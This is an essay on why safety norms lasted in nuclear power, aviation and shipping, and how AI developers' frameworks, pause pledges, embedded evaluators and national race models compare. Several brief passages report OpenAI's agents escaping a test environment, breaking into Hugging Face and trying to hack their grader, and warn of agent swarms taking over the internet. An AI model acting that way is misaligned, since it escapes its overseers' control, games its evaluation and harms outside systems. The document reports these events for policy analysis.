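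Port inspections have maintained a minimum standard for more than forty years, but they have not stopped owners from competing to avoid it. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, found that ships in poor condition were more likely to change their flag or the company that certifies them. Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to move to a new subsidiary in the three months after a detention. About 90 per cent of the world's registered shipowners are subsidiaries with a single ship, so the legal owner may have no other assets with which to pay the victims of a spill. Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates* reports that a growing number of ships sail with fraudulent registrations or certificates.

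### Did governments do the work?

Public officials back all three norms. Port inspectors work for governments, so the Paris agreement is hardly self-regulation. Airlines adopt the safety team's precautions voluntarily, but FAA inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it has not considered a risk the team identified. The FAA can also revoke an airline's right to operate. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the GAO, which audits for the United States Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. INPO could, however, report a dangerous plant to a regulator that had such authority.

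Offshore drilling offers unusually good evidence that governments matter. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies drilled in both. Britain had required operators since the early 1990s to show how they would manage the risks of each installation. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, resisted a similar requirement for years. Differences in drilling conditions and counting methods may account for some of the gap, but the attitudes of particular companies can't easily explain it.

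But the nuclear regulator was not strong when INPO gained its authority. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* takes its title from a question that an NRC official asked in 1987, when he thought the agency had given in to industry pressure. POGO is a watchdog group that wanted tougher regulation, so it had reason to choose damaging examples. Still, the $200,000 penalty at Peach Bottom changed little, and INPO could pay industry salaries and borrow engineers who ran similar plants, which gave it knowledge the regulator would have found hard to match.

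The norms most likely lasted because governments made the threat credible and the industry supplied much of the expertise. Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient". None of the three industries provides an example of a costly safety norm that lasted without a public authority able to stop offenders from operating.

### Why the survivors may mislead

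People study the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because it lasted. But an arrangement that seems successful can still fail later, as Boeing's arrangement with the FAA did after the Deepwater Horizon commission praised it. To learn whether shared fate preserves safety norms, we also need to look at industries where one company's accident hurt the others but the norm was still weak.

Safety norms have lasted in the chemical industry. When one company had an accident, the share prices of similar companies fell, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. These falls became much smaller after the industry's Responsible Care program began, even though the program did not make its members safer.

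Oil companies also depend on one another's reputations, and the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 led to a moratorium that affected careful drillers too. Yet industry officials told the commission investigating the spill that, before the disaster, the American Petroleum Institute's (API) standards had increasingly settled at a level almost any operator could meet. The API was also the industry's main lobbyist. The commission recommended a separate safety institute similar to INPO. *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* (Schrope, 2012) reported that the commission's members later gave the industry a C+ for its response to the disaster.

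These failures suggest that shared fate is not enough to make a safety norm last. The norms that lasted also had inspectors who could find a breach and someone who could penalize it. The five conditions apply to these norms as follows.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting differences between groups** | Mostly not met. Every utility joined INPO | Mostly not met. Nearly all large airlines take part | Partly met. Flags have different records |
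| **Gains for safer groups** | Met. Lower premiums and fewer shutdowns | Partly met. Accidents are costly, but passengers can't easily compare airlines | Partly met. Good flags attract fewer inspections |
| **Visible breaches** | Met for inspectors, not for the public | Mostly met for airlines, not for Boeing's software | Partly met. Owners can hide behind new flags and false papers |
| **Cheap and effective punishment** | Met, with the regulator's help | Met for airlines. The FAA can ground them | Met in port. A detained ship earns nothing |
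| **No easy entry for outsiders** | Met. A plant needs a license and insurance | Met. An airline needs the FAA's approval | Not met for registers, but ports can refuse ships |

The first row counts against cultural group selection as an explanation. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no careless outsiders for careful members to displace. Airlines that share data did not drive out a rival group that refused. Punishment and self-interest kept these norms going, and imitation between companies helped spread good practice. Competition between groups had a clearer role in shipping, where it favored lax flags at first, but less so once ports began to keep records.

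### How AI development compares

AI development has some of the features that helped these norms last. It has fewer leading companies than nuclear power, so the heads of the main American developers could easily meet in private, as nuclear executives do through INPO. AI accidents also alarm the public and can lead to new rules for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators.

But utilities could lend one another inspectors partly because they served different regions, so an engineer who learned how another utility ran its reactors could not use that knowledge to take its customers. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival might see the methods that give a company its lead. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, warned that oil companies might be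 reluctant to accept INPO-style inspections for much the same reason.

AI technology also changes faster than nuclear technology. American reactors stay in one place and use a few designs, so a lesson from one plant often applies to others and remains useful for years. A two-year inspection cycle would be far too slow for AI, since a developer may release several models in that time. Offshore drilling is a closer comparison in this respect because it involves new locations and equipment.

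Aviation's main advantage is that it has many near misses to learn from for every crash, and this may be the hardest advantage for AI developers to reproduce. Landing on a taxiway, for example, is the same kind of mistake as a landing that kills everyone on board. AI systems also fail often, but mostly by giving wrong answers or writing broken code, which may reveal little about how a much more capable system could cause a catastrophe. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment are more informative, but developers have seen far fewer of them, and a company that reports one may frighten its customers and investors.

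It is also unclear how much an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. In the example of the 26 utilities, an accident at one costs every other utility 100. Suppose instead that an accident at one AI company costs a rival 100 through new regulation but brings it customers worth 120. The rival would gain 20 overall, so it would have no commercial reason to pay for inspections that might have prevented the accident.

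## How have safety norms at AI companies fared so far?

The most widespread safety norm among AI developers is to publish a safety framework, which is much less demanding than the inspections that electric utilities accept from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google in May 2024.

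Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR had found that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish a framework, along with a report on each model's abilities and risks.

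Staff at some developers have objected when a rival fell short of a safety norm, which is a sign that the norm is real. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company, and one called the release "reckless". xAI published a report about six weeks later. The critics spoke for themselves, not their employers, and xAI may have planned to publish the report anyway.

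A published framework can also change what a company does. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4, because its testers could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Staff who worked on the policy believe that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) on these subjects. The work needed many busy departments to cooperate, and the published goal helped bring them together. The same staff are less sure that the policy improved security. They worry that it led the company to concentrate on guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give less attention to more ordinary precautions.

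The frameworks vary in quality. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google a C. Five others, including xAI and Meta, got a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people. The institute wants AI development to slow down, so it may grade harshly, but that wouldn't explain why some companies scored higher than others.

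### Promises with an exit

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its updated safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In its 2025 framework, Google likewise warned that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

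Such clauses make a company's promise depend on what its rivals do. Critics say the clauses invite a race to the bottom, because the least careful company can release all the others from their promises. The companies argue that one developer's safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them.

That defense works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, refusing to help does less good. But suppose the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, and that each system without safeguards has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so. One careless developer creates a 10 per cent risk, and a second raises it to 19 per cent. The second developer's precautions would therefore prevent almost as much risk as they would if its rival were careful.

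In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them instead. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic but objects that Anthropic has replaced a rule that could have stopped a release with a requirement to document it.

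Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies spent years stalling regulation and so created the race they now cite as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he said, the race might not have escalated. This is a fair criticism of the industry, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have kept its promise in 2026 without falling behind.

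The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. From the start, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Staff who worked on the policy never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main purposes, though they accept that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it was.

They also gave a reason for the change that had little to do with competitors. The policy had assumed that tests would reveal a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. But more than nine months after Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and despite a large randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, and could not show that it was low. They argued that a company that paused in this position might persuade nobody else to stop and would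 seem to be raising a false alarm.

Doubts about testing are a good reason to rewrite the policy, but a company with only those doubts could have kept a promise to stop if the evidence became clearer. The timing suggests the difficulty of keeping the promise mattered too. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next danger level within two years, at which point the policy seemed to require security against state-backed hackers. The staff who rewrote it saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic kept its promise for more than two years while doing so was manageable, and withdrew it when it might soon have had to accept a pause or heavy restrictions.

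### Nine hours in September

The argument about slowing down became much more public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right about this and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*).

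A few days later, on September 12, the heads of the leading American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., saying the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

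Amodei attributed his own change of mind to new evidence. Pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, he wrote, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By the summer of 2026, AI was speeding up the development of its successors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

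Another explanation is political. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had just finished two profitable quarters, and a company in the lead has something to gain if everyone slows down. Musk's support is harder to explain this way because his company was behind, although a company that is behind may also want time to catch up.

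The statements did not slow anyone down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favorable regulation or an election-season trick. Before Amodei published the essay, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one developer would only "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing.

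### What the evaluators can see

The most concrete promise that weekend came from Anthropic, which committed to embedding evaluators with employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it. The risk also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere staff use it.

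Anthropic had evaluators in its offices about a month after the promise, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). About two months after the promise, OpenAI announced a set of pilot projects with different terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff. SecureBio and Accenture also take part | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
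| **Access** | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, but not the staff's internal messages |
| **Contact with staff** | METR interviewed employees | Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list |
| **Removal of information** | Anthropic can remove confidential information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this limits its findings |
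| **Results by early December** | One report | Reports planned |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's working arrangements at Anthropic. The first result came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR published the estimate even though it was awkward for Anthropic, which had just called for a slower pace. The finding prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator can therefore put pressure on a developer even if it has no power over it.

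But readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals have the strongest interest in knowing whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but Anthropic also most wants to hide its methods from them. An evaluator can get around this problem only if rivals trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

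OpenAI's program disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that evaluators learn what they are missing from such conversations. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The projects are also short. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

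OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said in early December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access was not like an employee's.

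Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. This looks like an early stage of hollow compliance. An important difference from New York's emissions tests is that the evaluators insisted on the right to describe their limits publicly and used it within weeks.

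The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money. Mills reports that some groups are distrusted because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. Mowshowitz says Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, seems to be doing contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

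Even a fully independent evaluator would lack the power to make a developer act. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors answer to a public authority that can penalize the bank. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies must fix the problems it finds.

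### Promising less and doing more

Anthropic's delay in November was the clearest case of a developer giving something up. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

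The size of the sacrifice depends on the company's lead. CA23 (2026) expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety research when it most needs one. If the lead is that small now, a six-week delay would use up all of it. But the November date was part of Anthropic's own plan, so outsiders largely have to take the company's word for how long it waited.

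Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. The rule is meant to slow the process of AI systems building better AI systems. Reuters compared the wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level. The rule would then add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

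In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also considers the steps too small. He thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower development, and so would require an international agreement. If he is right, a developer could follow every voluntary practice now available and still leave most of the danger in place, so a norm's survival doesn't show that it is strict enough.

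Between February and November, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause and later delayed training voluntarily. Without a commitment, a company can delay when it has money and a lead, and skip the delay when it doesn't. This flexibility makes delaying less of a burden, but rivals cannot plan around a delay they have no reason to expect again. Between September and November, OpenAI promised employee-like access but then provided something narrower.

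Competitive pressure explains the dropped commitment and the hidden evidence fairly well, but it doesn't explain the delay. No one has shown that Anthropic's rivals were further behind in November than in February, and the company said publicly that no particular incident had prompted the decision. A changed view of the risk is a plausible reason, since Amodei had been describing one since September. Money may also have helped. Ortutay reports that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record, and more profitable airlines also tended to have fewer accidents.

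Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. AI companies' shares had fallen in September after the calls for a slowdown, according to Martin. Investors may see a short delay by one well-funded company very differently from a slowdown across the industry. One day's trading is also too little to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news.

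### When cautious people leave

Employees can influence which AI companies succeed by choosing where to work. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top" depends on companies losing senior staff to competitors in this way. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, grants that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

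Other people have left the frontier developers altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs a research group. He told Mills that he has since been invited to speak to current employees, who keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

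In an October 8 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more people to do so. Whether departures would punish unsafe developers depends on who leaves and where they go.

Suppose companies A and B each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 at A and 50 at B regularly argue for caution. If half of the cautious researchers at each company quit the industry, A loses 10 per cent of its researchers and B loses 2.5 per cent. The share of cautious researchers falls from 20 to 11 per cent at A and from 5 to 2.6 per cent at B. The more careful company therefore loses a larger part of its workforce and more of the people who argue for caution. If 25 cautious researchers move from B to A instead, B still loses 2.5 per cent of its researchers, but A gains them, and the industry keeps all of its cautious researchers.

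A general exodus is therefore a poor way to make safer companies grow faster than others. It could still work by persuading the public, or by slowing every frontier developer if enough of those who left were hard to replace. Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for persuasion. One researcher's absence can hardly have slowed Anthropic, but the warning drew wide attention, and the four leaders made their statements within days. The Hugging Face attack and the coming elections were pushing in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much the resignation added. An employee can give such a warning only once, and afterwards has no say in the company's release decisions.

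Outsiders have tried to punish Anthropic as well. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Within a week, the center counted more than 1,000 signers, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

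The record share offering went ahead. Anthropic's share price fell below its initial $83 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on November 30. The company announced that day that it was delaying training, but it had planned to begin in November and may have decided to wait earlier than the announcement.

By targeting Anthropic, the statement could discourage companies from making safety promises. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest safety grade in late 2025, and Anthropic had made a firmer promise to pause than many of its rivals. If critics punish companies more for breaking a promise than for never making one, a cautious lawyer will advise the next company to promise nothing. But if companies can break promises without penalty, their rivals have no reason to rely on those promises. Critics could avoid both problems by comparing companies' practices, such as how long they test and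 which outsiders they give access to, as well as their promises.

### Cheap norms and costly ones

Of these norms, publishing a framework has held up best so far. It takes little effort, anyone can see whether a company has done it, and two states now require it. The promise to stop has fared worst. Keeping it could have set a developer back by years, and when Anthropic withdrew it, no rival had reason to object, because OpenAI and Google had already made some of their own precautions conditional on what others did. The five conditions roughly predict this result. But so would a simpler rule, that companies keep norms as long as they sacrifice little by doing so, and there are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

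Developers differ, as the grades show, but the differences may not last. Both good practices and loopholes have spread by imitation. OpenAI partly copied the idea of embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's essay, and developers added clauses about competitors' behavior to their frameworks one after another. Because the four companies copy each other so closely, competition between careful and careless groups has had little chance to affect their norms.

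It is unclear whether being careful has helped AI companies commercially. Anthropic became the most valuable AI startup while presenting itself as the careful one, and Atlas Daily reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after it refused the Pentagon's demands. But that refusal concerned how the military could use its models, and customers may choose Claude mainly because it writes good code. Anthropic also did well in the months after it dropped its promise, which suggests few buyers cared about it.

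Evaluators have made breaches of safety norms more visible than they were a year earlier. Outsiders learned within three weeks that OpenAI's program fell short of its chief executive's pledge. But they still cannot see most of what happens during training, and Anthropic's removal of evidence shows how competition limits what they will learn.

Punishment is still the weakest part of these norms. Employees have criticized other companies, researchers have resigned and more than 1,000 people have signed a statement, but none of this is known to have lost a frontier developer a large customer or delayed its progress by a month. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem at Peach Bottom until the government closed the plant. The four American leaders also cannot keep developers that never adopted their norms out of the market. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments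 had published no framework by December 2025, and customers who find the leaders too slow can already switch to open-weight models from China.

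## Does rivalry between nations protect safety norms or erode them?

A government can require every developer in the country to test its models and close any that refuses, which the leading American developers can't do to one another. In the terms of the Price equation, a national law removes the variation within the country. If every American developer has to test and no foreign developer does, all the variation is between countries (F_ST is 1), and a careful American company no longer loses ground to a careless American rival.

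A company that follows its country's safety law may still fall behind careless companies abroad, and officials who expect their country's share of the world market to shrink may weaken that law.

Such a law has better prospects if it gives the country a benefit its rivals don't share, such as fewer accidents at home. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe benefits every nation, so, by the one-planet argument, competition between nations can't select for it.

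### Leaders, laggards and shared disasters

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to use a dangerous new technology. Both learn more about it over time, partly by luck, and each always knows how much the other has learned. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

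A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits may do better to deploy now, even at the risk of disaster. Losing leaves it worse off than winning by e, on a scale where disaster leaves it worse off by 1. Deploying now is the better bet if e, multiplied by the combined chance of victory and disaster, is greater than the chance of disaster. With a 39 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if e is above 0.22. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 1 per cent, and the chance of disaster is still 11 per cent, it gambles only if e is above about 0.92.

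A capable state that is behind and dreads losing can be more dangerous than two states that are level. If it catches up, it can compete using an AI system it understands better, and the risk falls. When hostility is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent, and neither does if the chance is above about 20 per cent. An advance that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would make the race more dangerous, because both states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding. This doesn't happen if they are already deploying everything they have. AI developers usually release their best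 models within months, so for them safer technology probably reduces the danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from Armstrong's model, in which the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. They add luck. Two states each choose a safety level once, and a state that is ahead by d wins with probability

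1/(1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. If two states are equally capable and one drops half its precautions, d is 0.5. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 per cent when m is 1, and to 95 per cent when m is 6. States generally take more risk in decisive races, because cutting corners gains them more.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they discover they are evenly matched. In the paper's main example, open knowledge makes the race safer than secrecy does when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

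Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This example fits the model only in part, because the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

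*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition among firms rather than states. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The firms decide once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so news of a rival's lead or lag can't change their plans. With enough rivals, firms race even though each expects to lose by building the technology, since a catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out just as much. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and that a cautious public project can make private developers more careful. A government could use these findings at home by merging developers or funding such a project, but it can't merge another country's developers.

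The first two models have conflicting implications for the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which a follower is six months behind the leader. Stafford's reasoning suggests that a laggard this close could be tempted to gamble, so letting it catch up might be safer. But in Emery-Xu's model, two states that know they are level cut the most corners if the race is decisive. American limits on chip exports are meant to widen the gap, and a wider gap could lead China to give up or only make it more desperate. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to control the gap and think reducing enmity may be more effective.

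### When a nation would stop by itself

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead a state to pause work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities). In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

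A simplified version brings out the logic. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and each state that races adds its own independent 15 per cent risk. State A's average payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

Whatever B does, A races if C is below about 2.3 and pauses if C is above about 2.8. Between those values, A pauses only if it trusts B to pause, so a believable promise would be enough. Roussel and colleagues describe these three cases and a fourth, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

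The result depends heavily on whether a second racer adds danger of its own. If only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, A would always race against a racing rival, however large C was. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats a follower outside an agreement as an independent source of catastrophe. This supports the assumption that a second racer adds danger, under which A might choose not to race. However, a pause by the leader alone would then leave the follower's part of the danger in place.

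It depends even more on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A government that believes the risk is 1 per cent would pause only if C were above 49, even if its rival also paused. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether to pause.

### Washington punishes restraint and imposes it

These models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but in the United States private companies build the AI systems and the government decides which of their choices to reward. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting rules soon after taking office, and the White House later published a plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the case for racing to the idea that the strongest nation is the safest,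 and that pausing for safety checks therefore leaves a country exposed. That idea is weaker when accidents with the technology would also harm the leading country.

The clearest case of a government punishing a developer's restraint is the U.S. government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

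The designation rested on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

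The ruling makes it riskier for any developer that sells to the military to build firm limits into a model, because the government may treat those limits as a threat. But the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, and a government without foreign rivals might also have objected to a supplier's conditions. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can punish restraint, but weaker evidence that rivalry with China made it do so. The punishment also didn't cripple Anthropic, which went on to hold its record share offering.

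That same year, the government also forced developers to hold back. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No group of developers has ever stopped a rival's release in this way.

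The two episodes are consistent if Washington wants control more than speed or caution. In that case, a developer's restraint lasts when officials agree with it. Restraint that officials impose also does little to reassure other countries that can't observe it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Fudenberg and Koh think their results, including the one about secrecy, might extend to the United States and China.

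### China and the Paris Call

China regulates its developers too, though much of its effort has gone into controlling the content models produce for the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The measures exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use.

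In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers and be more open about what the models can do. These promises resemble the ones developers made in Seoul, which the Chinese company Zhipu had signed. The record of Responsible Care is a reason not to read much into signatures alone, and the Future of Life Institute gave all three Chinese developers it graded in December 2025 a D or lower.

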